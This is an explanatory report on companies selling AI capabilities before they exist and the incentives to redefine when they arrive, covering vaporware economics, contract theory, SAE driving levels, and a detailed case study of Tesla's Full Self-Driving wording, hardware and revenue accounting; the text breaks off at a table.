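# Selling future AI capabilities in advance and the pressure to redefine when they arrive

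## Why companies sell AI capabilities early, and who decides when they have arrived

Companies that develop artificial intelligence often take money, sign contracts or win customers by promising capabilities that do not yet exist. Tesla has sold a driver-assistance package under the name Full Self-Driving (FSD) since 2016. Apple advertised a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, in 2024 and then delayed it. Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, agreed terms that would change once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most work. Someone eventually has to decide whether a promised capability has arrived, and that person often stands to gain or lose from the decision.

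Companies have long sold things before they exist. Developers sell flats from the architect's plans, and publishers sell subscriptions to issues nobody has written. A buyer can see whether a flat has been built, but whether a car "drives itself" or a computer program is "general" depends on the test conditions, the reliability required and whom the system is compared with. Acceptance criteria are the conditions a promised capability must meet to count as delivered, and the parties to AI deals often leave them vague. Definitional drift is a change in these criteria after the promise is made. They can be loosened so that a weaker system passes or tightened so that a strong one fails. Relabelling is when a seller presents a weaker or partial capability as the promised one.

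### Three ways to be paid for a future capability

In an advance sale, the customer pays now for something the seller will deliver later, as buyers of Tesla's package did. The seller is the first to judge whether the capability has arrived, because it writes the software, chooses the release date and picks the name that appears on the screen. A customer who disagrees has to persuade a court, an arbitrator or a regulator, usually years afterwards. The seller benefits from declaring arrival early, because doing so ends its obligation and lets it count deferred revenue, meaning money received for something it still owes, as revenue. A strict test helps a customer who will get a refund if the product fails, but does little for one who will only have to wait another year.

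A company pre-announces a capability to sell products it already has, as Apple did when it advertised upcoming Siri features alongside its new phones. Customers receive the phone they paid for, but the missing feature has no separate price, so if it never arrives, even a sympathetic judge has trouble calculating how much the company owes. The company again decides when the feature is ready, while courts and advertising regulators decide only whether the advertisements misled people. Most of the company's gain comes from the initial sale, before anyone declares the feature ready. Declaring it ready early then protects the company's reputation and weakens any lawsuit, while declaring it late may cost the company very little on phones it has already sold.

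Under a milestone clause, rights or payments change when a stated event occurs. An investor may promise a second instalment once a start-up's system passes a test. The buyer of a company may agree to an earn-out, a part of the purchase price that falls due only if the business meets agreed targets after the sale. The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI is another example, although it mainly concerned rights to technology. The party that must pay or give something up benefits if the milestone is declared met late, while the other party benefits if it is declared met early. Depending on the wording of the contract, one company's board, both companies together, or a panel of outside experts could make the declaration. Unlike a car buyer ticking a box on an order form, both sides normally have lawyers and know what the declaration is worth before they sign.

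### Why early selling can be honest, and how it misleads

A developer needs money before it has a product, and prepayments let it raise that money without paying interest or giving up shares. Orders are also better evidence of demand than survey answers, since the people placing them have something at stake. Selling early helps buyers plan, too. A hospital choosing software for the next five years would like to know what its supplier intends to add next year, even if the date is only a guess.

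The seller knows far more than the buyer about the state of the work. In an advertisement, a feature that engineers have scheduled for the spring looks much the same as one that depends on an unsolved research problem. The buyer of the second is funding research that may fail, and often pays the price of a finished product.

Economists have studied early product announcements since the 1980s, mostly in the computer industry. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) starts from the fact that many goods become more valuable as more people use compatible ones. The existing users of an old standard, its installed base, hold back new ones because the first people to switch suffer most from being incompatible with everyone else. An early announcement can change the outcome by persuading some people who would have bought the old product to wait for the new one, which then launches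 with customers already waiting. Farrell and Saloner concluded that the effect on welfare is ambiguous, since the announcement may help a better technology overcome this inertia or may leave owners of the old one stranded.

Levy (1996), in *Vaporware*, asked what happens when firms can make false product announcements. The software industry uses "vaporware" for software that misses its promised release date, usually by a long way. Levy, then an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, used it for deliberate falsehoods. In his model, two firms sell near-identical products, each more useful the more people own it. One firm will release an upgrade at date 3, 4 or 5, and buyers do not know which. Those who shop just before the upgrade buy from the upgrading firm, which can charge them more than its costs. A firm that will be ready only at date 5 would therefore like buyers to expect date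 3. But when date 3 passes with no upgrade, buyers revise their beliefs, so the lie damages the firm's reputation for honesty and makes its next announcement less valuable to it. Levy found that a firm able to upgrade early tells the truth, while a slower firm lies only if buyers are inclined to believe it.

Later work is less pessimistic. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, modelled announcements as "cheap talk", statements that cost nothing to make, and found that they can still convey some information about a product's quality when the firm cares about its reputation. Prasad Mishra and Bhabra (2001), in *Assessing the economic worth of new product pre‐announcement signals*, studied share prices around announcements and found that investors rewarded those that came with evidence and were hard to reverse, and ignored bluffs. *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware* describes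 how an established firm may also use a false announcement to discourage a rival from developing the same product.

Bayus, Jain and Rao (2001) collected 123 important software products that firms had announced before launch between 1985 and 1995, and compared the promised dates with the actual ones. About 47% arrived more than three months late. They combined the data with a game-theoretic model of announcements as signals to competitors, and concluded that some firms used vaporware deliberately to keep others out of a market. The delays alone could not have shown this, because a firm that was honestly too optimistic could be just as late as one that was bluffing.

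This literature has limits as evidence about AI. Its samples come from packaged software of the 1980s and 1990s, and companies training neural networks may not miss their dates at a similar rate. The buyers in its models also pay for today's product, so the results apply more to pre-announcements than to advance sales. A larger problem is defining what counts as late. The researchers could measure a delay because everyone agreed on the day the program went on sale. Levy mentioned in a footnote that Microsoft's rivals doubted the promised features of its MS-DOS 5.0 operating system as well as the date, and he treated the two kinds of false promise as having the same effect. They differ with AI, because a company can release a product on the promised day, under the promised name, and its customers may still argue for years over whether it is what they were promised.

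### What a promise leaves open

Such arguments are a special case of a general problem with contracts. In *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, the published version of his Nobel lecture, Hart (2017) observed that real contracts are ambiguous and omit important things, so a great deal depends on who has the right to decide whatever the parties left out. Hart and Sanford Grossman called this right the residual control right.

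Hart's example is a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant needs pure coal, but coal can contain many impurities, and nobody can list in advance which ones will matter. Ten years later, ash turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to dig but more expensive to burn. The mine's owner can supply it without breaking the contract, and can demand a high price for switching to low-ash coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. Hart and his co-authors also use the example of private prisons. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene and education in detail but the quality of the guards much less thoroughly, so a company can save money by hiring cheap guards.

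"Drives itself" is the same sort of promise as "pure coal". When the parties sign, they cannot list every junction, snowfall and roadworks layout that will matter. In an advance sale, the seller holds the residual control right because it owns the software and decides what to release. It can use that right in its own favour without being cynical. In a model by Hart and John Moore, each party sincerely thinks it reasonable to get the best outcome for itself that the contract permits. That is an extreme assumption, as Hart says, but a milder version would be enough for the meaning of the promise to drift without anybody lying.

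There is much less room for argument when the outcome depends on something both sides can check. Hart cites a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of venture capital contracts in information technology, software and telecommunications, where control frequently depends on verifiable financial measures. For instance, the investor takes over the board if earnings fall below a stated level. Hart also reports a laboratory experiment in which student buyers chose between a contract that fixed the price in advance and one that let them set it later within a range. Under the fixed contract, no trade took place if the seller's costs turned out high, so fully rational players would have chosen the flexible one. But buyers chose the fixed price a good part of the time and earned more by it, because sellers who felt short-changed under the flexible contract retaliated with poor performance. The experiment dealt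 with prices, so it applies to acceptance criteria only by analogy, but it suggests that precise criteria are worth having even when they will sometimes fit the eventual technology badly.

As a contract term, AGI is much harder to verify than a financial measure. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares how the companies describe it. OpenAI refers to outperforming humans at "most economically valuable work", Google refers to matching them at most cognitive tasks, and Microsoft describes a common view that AGI means matching human performance at all tasks. None of them specifies which humans, and it could take years for AI to get from most tasks to all of them.

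### The SAE levels of driving automation

Automated driving has a shared vocabulary. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a voluntary standard from an association of engineers, sorts driving features into six levels according to how the person and the system divide the driving.

At Level 0 the person does all the driving. A Level 1 feature either steers or controls speed, and a Level 2 feature does both, while the driver watches the road and steps in when necessary. From Level 3 upwards the system performs the whole driving task. At Level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 nobody needs to be ready, because the system brings the car to a safe state by itself if something fails. Levels 1 to 4 apply only within stated limits, such as certain roads, speeds or weather, which engineers call the operational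 design domain. Level 5 has no such limits and covers anywhere a typically skilled person could reasonably drive. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide, says "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving", so for most purposes the line that matters to a customer falls between Levels 2 and 3.

The levels have a serious weakness as acceptance criteria, though. SAE International describes them as "assigned, rather than measured". No complete set of tests can establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A feature designed for Level 4 remains Level 4 on a prototype while a test driver supervises it, and a failure on a particular road does not automatically lower its level. That makes sense for engineers who need to know what role the designers intended for the human. But a customer who wants to know whether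 a promise has been kept has to rely on the seller's answer. The standard does not help with the phrase "self-driving" either. SAE International advises against it because people use it for everything from a car with no driver present to one that performs any part of the driving.

### A simple model of relabelling

The seller's temptation can be put in a few symbols. Suppose a company has already taken a price P from each buyer. It can deliver the full capability at a cost of C per buyer, or refund P. Or it can relabel: ship a weaker version that costs c, and declare the promise kept. Relabelling carries a risk. With probability q, a court or regulator rejects the weaker version and the company has to pay D. Relabelling also costs r in future sales, as disappointed customers go elsewhere. The expected cost of relabelling is therefore

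c + qD + r.

Relabelling costs less than delivery when q is below (C − c − r)/D, and less than a refund when q is below (P − c − r)/D.

In an invented example, P is $8,000, C is $6,000, c is $500, D is $10,000 and r is $1,000. If the chance of rejection is 0.1, relabelling costs $500 + $1,000 + $1,000 = $2,500, far less than either honest course.

| Chance of rejection (q) | Expected cost of relabelling | Cheapest course if full delivery is possible | Cheapest course if it is impossible |
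|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | $2,500 | Relabel | Relabel |
| 0.45 | $6,000 | Relabel or deliver (equal) | Relabel |
| 0.55 | $7,000 | Deliver | Relabel |
| 0.65 | $8,000 | Deliver | Relabel or refund (equal) |
| 0.80 | $9,500 | Deliver | Refund |

Relabelling beats delivery until the chance of rejection, q, reaches 0.45. If the company cannot deliver at any price, relabelling beats a refund until q reaches 0.65. Between those two values, a company would keep its promise if it could and relabel if it couldn't, so the temptation to relabel is greatest when the technology has turned out harder than expected. A smaller penalty also makes relabelling more attractive. If the worst a court will do is order the refund the company should have paid anyway, D falls to $8,000, and relabelling beats a voluntary refund until q passes 0.81.

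Vague wording also saves the seller money in this model. A looser promise makes it harder for a court to hold that the weaker version broke it, which lowers q, and each reduction of 0.1 in q saves the seller $1,000 per buyer. Damage to the seller's reputation could offset this saving, but at q = 0.1, lost future sales would have to reach $4,500 per buyer before delivery cost no more than relabelling. A loss that large seems plausible for a supplier whose customers renew every year, but less so for a company that sells each customer one car a decade.

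The model leaves out waiting, which may be the most attractive option. A company that keeps the money and postpones delivery avoids all three costs for now, and C may fall in the meantime. However, Hendricks and Singhal (1997) studied 101 firms that missed deadlines for introducing products and found that announcing the delay cut their market value by 5.25% on average. That gives managers another reason to say a capability has arrived before it has. The model also treats relabelling as a calculated choice, but it may come from an optimistic team interpreting a vague promise generously.

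A party that loses money when a capability arrives has the same sort of reason to tighten the criteria as a prepaid seller has to loosen them. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an investor owes a start-up $100 million once the start-up's system reaches a milestone, and the system has arguably reached it. The investor can concede and pay the $100 million, or argue that the milestone meant something harder. The dispute would cost it $3 million in legal fees and $5 million in damaged relations with other start-ups, and if it lost, it would also owe the $100 million plus $10 million in interest and costs. If its probability of losing is q, the expected cost of the dispute is $8 million + q × $110 million, which is $63 million at even odds. The investor does better by holding out unless its chance of losing exceeds about 84%.

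Fletcher and Khan see this pressure in the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership. They argue that a contractual threshold changes both companies' incentives even if the technology stays the same, and that it may reward delay, greater ambiguity or shifting definitions. Their argument is about incentives, so evidence that either company acted on them would have to come from the record of the deal.

### Telling a better test from a convenient one

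Criteria also change for good reasons. People who write a test for a capability that does not exist yet have to guess what it will look like, and some of their guesses are bad. For example, a company might promise that its assistant will score 90% on a published exam, then discover that the exam's answers had leaked into the training data. The assistant could then pass by recalling the answers, so a buyer who treated every revision as a trick would hold the seller to a test that no longer measures the promised capability.

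SAE International's revisions to its driving levels are a fair example of redefinition done openly. SAE International (2016) kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of the 2014 version and listed what it had changed. In the 2021 edition, SAE explained that its engineers had replaced the term "driving mode" with "operational design domain" because "driving mode" was imprecise and excluded many of the conditions that limit a feature. Outsiders can check that reason, and the change did not affect how much any company owed in refunds.

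For harder cases, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposes an audit of who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify the result, and who may revise the wording. He argues that whoever sets the operative definition of AGI also determines when anyone can say it has arrived, which affects company valuations and regulation. He adds that a definition lacks independence when the party behind it profits from it, but is not false for that reason alone.

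He also applied the framework to the claim that the AI systems of 2024 and 2025 already amounted to AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on human psychometrics, on how efficiently a system learns new skills, or on a ladder of capability levels did not, and an economic definition could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, and newer systems might well get different verdicts. But the exercise shows that an interested party can often find a respectable definition that gives the answer it wants without misstating any facts about a system.

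Motive alone is therefore a poor way to judge a change, since a company may have a sound reason for it and also profit from it. Timing is a better guide. A revision announced before anyone knows how the system will score deserves more trust than one that appears a month before the deadline, after a poor result. A revision that makes the proposer's own task harder also deserves more trust. The company with the leaked exam could publish its scores on both the old and new tests, and let an outsider run the new one.

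When customers have prepaid, a refund offer is a more demanding check on a seller who changes the definition. A seller who believes the original criterion was a mistake can say so and let everyone who paid under it choose between the revised product and their money back. In the invented example above, refunds could cost up to $8,000 a buyer, so a seller who changed the definition to avoid that expense has little reason to offer them.

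## What Tesla promised buyers of Full Self-Driving, and how the wording changed

Tesla does not pay for conventional advertising. A federal court in California noted that the company "reaches consumers directly through its website" (quoted in *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case*, 2025), with support from its social media accounts, sales events and the Twitter account of its chief executive, Elon Musk. The wording of Tesla's order page is therefore good evidence of what buyers of Full Self-Driving thought they were paying for, and web archives hold many old versions of the page.

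Migliaccio & Rathod LLP's *Class Action Complaint* (2026) collects much of this wording. The law firm filed it for David Waller, a Kentucky man who paid $7,000 for the package in 2020. The firm chose the quotations to win a case, but most come from archived pages, filmed events and transcripts of investor calls, so anyone can check them.

### The promise of October 2016

On 19 October 2016 Tesla announced that every new car would have eight cameras, twelve ultrasonic sensors and a forward-facing radar. It wrote on its blog that "All Tesla vehicles produced in our factory now have full self-driving hardware". Musk told reporters the same day that the cameras and computing power were enough for Level 5, the highest of SAE International's levels of driving automation.

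Buyers paid $5,000 for Enhanced Autopilot, which contained nearly all the features that worked at the time, and another $3,000 for "Full Self-Driving Capability". According to Migliaccio & Rathod LLP, the extra $3,000 bought little beyond a right to later software. Tesla said the owner would "get in and tell your car where to go", and that without instructions the car would take a destination from the calendar or drive home. It would handle roundabouts, crowded freeways and city streets without lane markings. Tesla promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" and a probability of safety at least twice the average human driver's.

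These were fairly good acceptance criteria. A passenger can see whether the person in the driver's seat has to do anything, and a statistician with enough crash data could test "twice as safe". But Tesla left the date open. It made the features depend on software validation and regulatory approval, and did not say what validation would involve.

Both conditions concerned future events, but Tesla said the cars it was selling already had the necessary hardware. Musk told investors in May 2017 that every Tesla built since October 2016 had the sensors and computing power for at least Level 4 or 5 autonomy. In annual reports he signed in February 2018 and February 2019, Tesla also described this as the hardware needed for full self-driving.

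According to newspaper reports cited by Migliaccio & Rathod LLP, the announcement surprised Tesla's engineers, some of whom thought Musk was promising something impossible. Sterling Anderson, who ran the Autopilot programme, told sales and marketing staff not to call the technology "autonomous" or "self-driving". Employees who had worked on a promotional video later said that software had mapped the car's route in advance and that the car had hit a fence during filming. Musk made the promise against the advice of the person in charge of building the system, but these accounts do not show that Musk disbelieved it.

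In August 2016, after a crash in Beijing, Tesla adopted more cautious wording on its Chinese website, replacing the term for "self-driving" with one that translates as "self-assisted driving". It made no similar change to its American site.

### Prices and forecast dates

About two years after the launch, Tesla took the package off its order page because of what it called "confusion". Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reported that customers could still order it for $5,000 and that sales advisers were warning them about its activation. The package returned to the page in 2019, at $5,000 with a new car or $7,000 after delivery. By June 2020 it cost $7,000 with a new car, and the price later peaked at $15,000. Hilotin reported in *Tesla* that it had fallen to $8,000 by September 2025. The first price of $3,000 is not directly comparable with the later ones, because buyers in 2016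 also needed Enhanced Autopilot.

In May 2020, Musk announced that the price of Full Self-Driving would increase to $8,000 and said it would keep rising as the software came closer to full self-driving. Once it got there, he said, the package would probably be worth more than $100,000. Early buyers were paying for a future capability at what Musk presented as a discount. But the price fell by almost half after 2023, while the software was improving.

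His forecasts gave buyers the dates that the order page left out:

| When Musk spoke | What he expected | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | "Full autonomy" | In about three years |
| June 2016 | "Complete autonomy" | In less than two years |
| June 2017 | A coast-to-coast demonstration drive | End of 2017 |
| February 2019 | "Feature complete" self-driving | 2019 |
| April 2019 | No need to touch the wheel | About the second quarter of 2020 |
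| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis on the road | 2020 |
| December 2020 | Level 5 | 2021 |
| January 2021 | A car that drives more reliably than a person | 2021 |

The targets changed along with the dates. In February 2019 Musk used "feature complete" to mean a car that would find its owner in a car park and drive all the way to the destination without intervention, and he said he was certain of it. By January 2020 he was using the same phrase to mean "some chance" of getting from home to work without intervention. A system that managed one commute in twenty would meet the later definition but not the earlier one. Changing a definition in a forecast has fewer consequences for a company than changing it in a contract, but buyers were reading the forecasts. Waller listed about a dozen news articles he had relied on, mostly from Electrek, and several had Musk's predictions in the headline.

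Musk often said regulators were the obstacle. In April 2020 he wrote that the functionality still looked good for that year and that regulatory approval was "the big unknown". Outsiders could not easily test this explanation while regulators had no finished system to reject.

### From "Capability" to "Supervised"

When the package returned to the order page in 2019, Tesla described it as a list of features. A parked car would drive to its owner in a car park. Recognition of traffic lights and stop signs, and automatic driving on city streets, were "coming later this year". Below the list, Tesla said that the features then available needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. It also added the condition that activation depended on the features proving far more reliable than human drivers over billions of miles.

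Tesla added the word "supervised" to the software's name in March 2024, with version 12.3.3, according to Electrek's *Tesla retroactively added 'supervised' to FSD contracts owners signed years ago*. It updated the order page later that year, shortly before its robotaxi event. In *Tesla Updates FSD Package, Can Now Only Buy FSD Supervised*, Singh compared the new page with an archived copy and found that Tesla had changed the conditions as well as the name.

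| Change | Earlier wording | Later wording | What Tesla took out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, description | "no action required by the person in the driver's seat" | A list of features that "require active driver supervision" | The account of a whole journey without a driver |
| 2024, name | "Full Self-Driving Capability" | "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" | The suggestion of a capability still to come |
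| 2024, condition | "reliability far in excess of human drivers" | "development and regulatory approval" | The only standard of performance |
| 2024, updates | "your car will be continuously upgraded" | No equivalent | The commitment to keep improving a car already sold |

The change of condition may matter most. The old sentence protected Tesla from complaints about delay, but it also implied that the company was working toward unsupervised driving. A company has no reason to demonstrate superhuman reliability over billions of miles for a system that a person will always supervise. The new wording refers only to "development", so Tesla could satisfy it fully by finishing a supervised system.

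Singh thought future customers should expect only a supervised system, but could not tell what the change meant for people who had already paid. Tesla's support page still mentioned full autonomy, so for a time the company described the same product in two ways. By September 2025, Hilotin reported, Tesla was selling the package with disclaimers that the system was not autonomous and came with no guarantee of autonomy. Tesla had removed most of the original promise from the order page a year earlier, but coverage that month treated the disclaimers as a sudden abandonment of it. A looser definition of FSD in Musk's proposed pay award added to that impression.

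The 2024 wording was better for new customers because it described what they would actually get. A seller is free to stop making a promise, but its obligations to earlier buyers are a separate matter. The order page did not offer those buyers a choice between the narrower product and a refund.

### Subscriptions, and other names abroad

In February 2026 Tesla stopped selling the package for a single payment in the United States and offered it only by subscription. Tesla's American subscription agreement calls the product a "driver assistance program" and lets the company change the price with a month's notice. Tesla uses similar terms in its Australian agreement, where it adds that features are "subject to change" and need compatible hardware but keeps the old condition about billions of miles.

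A subscription largely avoids the problem of selling a capability in advance. The customer pays for what the car can do this month and can cancel if that is not enough, so nobody has to decide later whether a promised capability has arrived. But subscribers give up the fixed price that Musk once told customers to lock in early. If unsupervised driving arrives, Tesla can charge subscribers more for it, whereas people who bought the package outright can argue that they have already paid.

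The product's name now depends on the country. On its European site, Tesla refers to "Full Self-Driving (FSD) Capability, now Tesla Assisted Driving Basic". In the summer of 2026, Tesla still used the old name in the Middle East, on its United Arab Emirates page *Full Self-Driving Capability Transfers* and its Jordanian page *Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, where it also still told customers what "full autonomy" would depend on.

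The European wording goes further than the American order page did in 2024. The American change applied to future sales, but the European sentence uses "now" to apply the new name to a package that owners bought under the old one. A European who paid for full self-driving can now find the purchase listed as basic assisted driving. Tesla may simply have been trying to satisfy regulators, since German officials had objected to the name "Autopilot" as early as October 2016.

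### The purchase agreements that owners could not open

On 3 June 2026, Electrek reported that Tesla had added "supervised" to purchase agreements from years before the company used the word. Its main source was Oliver Abcarius, who bought FSD for his 2018 Model 3 on 12 August 2019. While preparing a refund claim, he looked for the agreement in his Tesla account. Gizmodo's *Tesla Owners Say Their Old FSD Contracts Were Quietly Changed* describes his screenshot, which shows the document titled "Full-Self Driving (Supervised) – August 12, 2019". The link to the document led to an invalid page.

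Abcarius said he also could not open the purchase agreement for his wife's 2020 Model Y, which came with FSD. Every other document on the two accounts opened normally, including agreements for cars without the package. Electrek confirmed the problem with other owners who had FSD on cars with the older Hardware 3 computer, but did not say how many. Tesla did not immediately respond to Gizmodo's request for comment, and Electrek's article includes no explanation from the company.

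This evidence is weaker than the headlines. It consists of a new title on an old document and a link that no longer works. Neither outlet published an original agreement alongside a version whose text Tesla had rewritten. The changes may have an innocent explanation. If Tesla's website applies the current product name to every past order, the 2024 renaming could have changed the titles and broken the links at the same time. That would explain the Model 3 document better than the Model Y one, which was an ordinary car purchase agreement.

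Whatever the cause, the missing documents matter to people with claims. In 2025, a federal judge certified classes of buyers covering purchases from October 2016 to July 2024, according to Stempel (2025). An archived order page can show what Tesla offered the public on a given day, but a buyer may need the agreement to prove what they and Tesla signed. Electrek suggested that deliberate removal might amount to spoliation, the legal term for destroying or altering evidence, and advised owners to record whether their agreements still opened. Tesla had deleted its October 2016 blog post about self-driving hardware in August 2024, while lawsuits were under way. Web archives have copies of that post, but they do not normally hold documents from private customer accounts.

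### The Hardware 3 computer

Tesla began fitting Hardware 3 (HW3) in April 2019, instead of the computers it had called sufficient in 2016. Musk told investors that month that all cars in production had the necessary hardware, "computer and otherwise", and that only the software needed improving. In January 2023, as its successor Hardware 4 (also called AI4) was entering production, he still said that every car Tesla sold could gain FSD "just from uploading software".

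Musk first retreated in January 2025, when he was asked on an earnings call whether Hardware 3 cars would need new computers. He said Tesla would have to upgrade them for people who had bought FSD. He said this would be "painful and difficult, but we'll get it done", and that he was glad not many people had bought the package. On 22 April 2026 he said that "Hardware 3 simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". He added that Tesla had once thought it would, but that the computer had only an eighth of Hardware 4's memory bandwidth.

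Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a processor can fetch data from memory. A driving system runs a neural network on new camera images many times a second, and each time the processor has to read the network's stored parameters, often from memory outside the chip. If it reads all of them 20 times a second, a chip with a bandwidth of 28 gigabytes per second can run a network of at most 1.4 gigabytes, and one with 224 gigabytes per second can run a network of at most 11.2 gigabytes. Engineers can compress the network or run it less often, but either change tends to make the system less accurate or slower to react.

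Musk gave a different explanation for the shortfall at Tesla's shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026. He said the design had called for HW3 to have about a third of AI4's bandwidth, but an error in the chip's network controller had reduced it to an eighth. He blamed a component design from an outside supplier and called the problem "like a hardware defect", according to *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. His account is consistent with the 68 gigabytes per second Tesla had advertised for each HW3 chip, which is a little under a third of AI4's 224. An eighth of 224 is 28, or about 41% of the advertised rate. Wietlisbach (2026), in *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu*, noted that this was Musk's first admission of a hardware fault in these cars. Musk did not name the supplier or say when Tesla had found the error.

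About 4 million cars have the computer, and an estimated 300,000 of their owners bought FSD, according to WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026). The smaller number better measures the broken promise, although other owners may have paid more for a car they believed could drive itself after a later upgrade.

The defect explains at most part of the failure. Cars built from October 2016 to early 2019 had earlier computers, and Tesla had made the same claim about those. AI4, which has eight times HW3's effective bandwidth, did not drive customers' cars unsupervised in December 2026 either. A working controller would have given HW3 more capacity, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough for unsupervised driving.

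The defect could still change the legal argument. WinFuture points out that the law treats a hardware fault differently from a misjudgment of how much computing power a task needs. Tesla can defend a misjudgment as an honest forecast about an unsolved problem, but a chip that runs at 41% of its advertised rate already fell short when it was sold. The legal outcome may depend heavily on when Tesla learned of the fault.

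### From a retrofit to a discount on a new car

Tesla offered owners less as its admissions became plainer. In April 2026 Musk said Tesla would offer them a replacement computer and that their cars would also need new cameras. He said service centres would be too slow and proposed small factories in large cities to do the work. Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026) reported that on the next earnings call, in July, Tesla gave no timetable or commitment and Musk pointed to computers still in development.

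Before the October call, shareholders again asked when owners would learn whether they could upgrade for free. Shareholders vote on questions in advance, and this one ranked fifth, with votes representing 652,900 shares. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla passed over it and answered lower-ranked questions. Tesla did take a question about unsupervised driving in customers' cars, which its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, now expected around the second quarter of 2027. Earlier in the year, Musk had forecast the fourth quarter of 2026 at the earliest (Electrek, 2026).

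At the December meeting, Musk offered HW3 owners who had bought FSD a free transfer of the package to a new Tesla and a discount on that car. He did not give the size of the discount or a starting date, and he announced no retrofit. WinFuture adds that Tesla has reportedly cancelled AI4.5, which had seemed the most likely replacement chip, and that two later generations currently use so much power that they could shorten a car's range.

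Tesla had already offered free transfers in several countries as a sales promotion, and in Canada it ended the offer for cars delivered after 31 March 2026, according to Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Transfer Program*. The December offer therefore partly restores something that some owners could have had months earlier. It is worth nothing to owners who do not want another Tesla, and those who accept will move their package to a car that, for now, also needs supervision.

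A refund would be simpler, but assuming the 300,000 buyers paid an average of $8,000 each, refunds would cost Tesla $2.4 billion, whereas a transfer brings in the price of a new car. A group of owners organised from the Netherlands, with about 9,500 verified members in 42 countries, is preparing legal action to seek refunds and compensation for the lower value of their cars.

### The case for Tesla

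Tesla has a reasonable answer to the charge that it sold a finished self-driving car. From the first week, it stated on its order page that full self-driving depended on validation and regulatory approval. From 2019 it told buyers explicitly that the features then available did not make the car autonomous. Someone who read the page before paying knew that the capability did not exist yet and that Tesla had set no date for full autonomy. Tesla can also argue that Musk's forecasts were opinions, some stated with uncertainty, and that "we did think at one point it would" describes an honest mistake about HW3.

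The software has also improved a great deal. Singh, writing in 2024, called the step from version 11 to version 12 a huge upgrade. Tesla began releasing version 15 in North America on 21 November 2026 and says that it handles critical safety situations 25 times better than the previous version, but that figure means little unless we know which situations the company counted. The number of paying users is more convincing evidence. FSD had 1.7 million worldwide by December, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉2026年股东大会* (2026), and many of them subscribe and could cancel, which suggests that the supervised product is worth having in its own right.

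These arguments work best for owners with the newer computer, whose cars can run version 15. If Elluswamy's forecast is right, they may yet get what the old order page described, years late. HW3 owners have a reduced version called v14 Lite, and Musk has not committed to bringing version 15 to their cars. The conditions on the order page don't help Tesla much with these owners either, because they warned that the software might take time and that regulators might refuse permission, but a buyer who read every word would still have believed that the car's computer was good enough.

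## How Tesla's revenue and Musk's pay depend on what counts as Full Self-Driving

Tesla received the cash immediately when customers bought Full Self-Driving (FSD) outright, but American accounting rules do not let it count the whole payment as revenue until it has delivered what it owes. Since November 2025, when shareholders approved a new pay award for Musk, part of his pay has also depended on how many people have FSD. Both the timing of Tesla's revenue and the size of Musk's pay therefore depend on what counts as FSD, and people inside Tesla are the first to decide that.

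### From a customer's payment to revenue

ASC 606 is the American accounting standard for revenue from contracts with customers. It requires a company to break each sale into performance obligations, which are promises to provide a separate good or service. The company divides the price among these promises and counts each share as revenue when it keeps the promise, either all at once or over time.

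*Revenue Recognition*, a note to Tesla's accounts for 2025, lists several such promises that come with a car: internet connectivity, access to "FSD (Supervised)" features and their maintenance, free use of Tesla's Supercharger stations, and software updates. Tesla estimates what each would sell for on its own, based partly on its costs and partly on what other firms charge for similar options. It counts the price of the car itself as revenue on delivery, and spreads the revenue from connectivity and updates evenly over the time it expects the customer to own the car. It counts the money for FSD features as revenue "when functionality is delivered to the customer", and until then records it as deferred revenue, which is a liability.

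Suppose, with invented figures, that a customer pays $48,000 for a Tesla, including $8,000 for FSD, before Tesla has finished one of the promised driving functions. Tesla expects the customer to keep the car for eight years.

| Part of the purchase | Share of the price | When Tesla counts it as revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Car | $39,000 | On delivery of the car |
| Driving functions that already work | $5,400 | On delivery of the car |
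| Driving function still to come | $2,000 | When Tesla delivers the function |
| Maintenance of the driving functions | $600 | Evenly over eight years |
| Connectivity and updates | $1,000 | Evenly over eight years |

When Tesla delivers the car, it records $44,400 as revenue and defers $3,600. Over the next two years it records another $400 for the services, leaving $3,200 deferred. It then releases the missing function in a software update and records $2,000 at once, although the customer pays nothing more. If 150,000 customers were waiting for the same function, the update adds $300 million to that quarter's revenue.

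Postponing the function doesn't reduce Tesla's reported profit, because the $2,000 stays deferred, but a refund would reduce it. If Tesla gave up on the function after two years and returned the $8,000, only $2,450 would still be deferred. The other $5,550 would come out of current profit, because Tesla had already counted it as revenue.

Tesla does not explain in the note which driving functions it still owes, or how well a function has to work before it counts as delivered. It also describes the product only as FSD (Supervised), although many owners bought it under an older name and with a broader promise. If Tesla decides that it owes those owners only supervised driving, it can recognize all their money as revenue without ever delivering unsupervised driving. If it treats unsupervised driving as a separate promise, it has to defer some of that revenue until it delivers the feature or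 settles the obligation another way. Settlement would be the only option for owners with the HW3 computer, which Tesla says cannot run unsupervised driving.

### What the $3.9 billion covers

Tesla publishes one set of figures for all the promises that come with its cars, in millions of dollars:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
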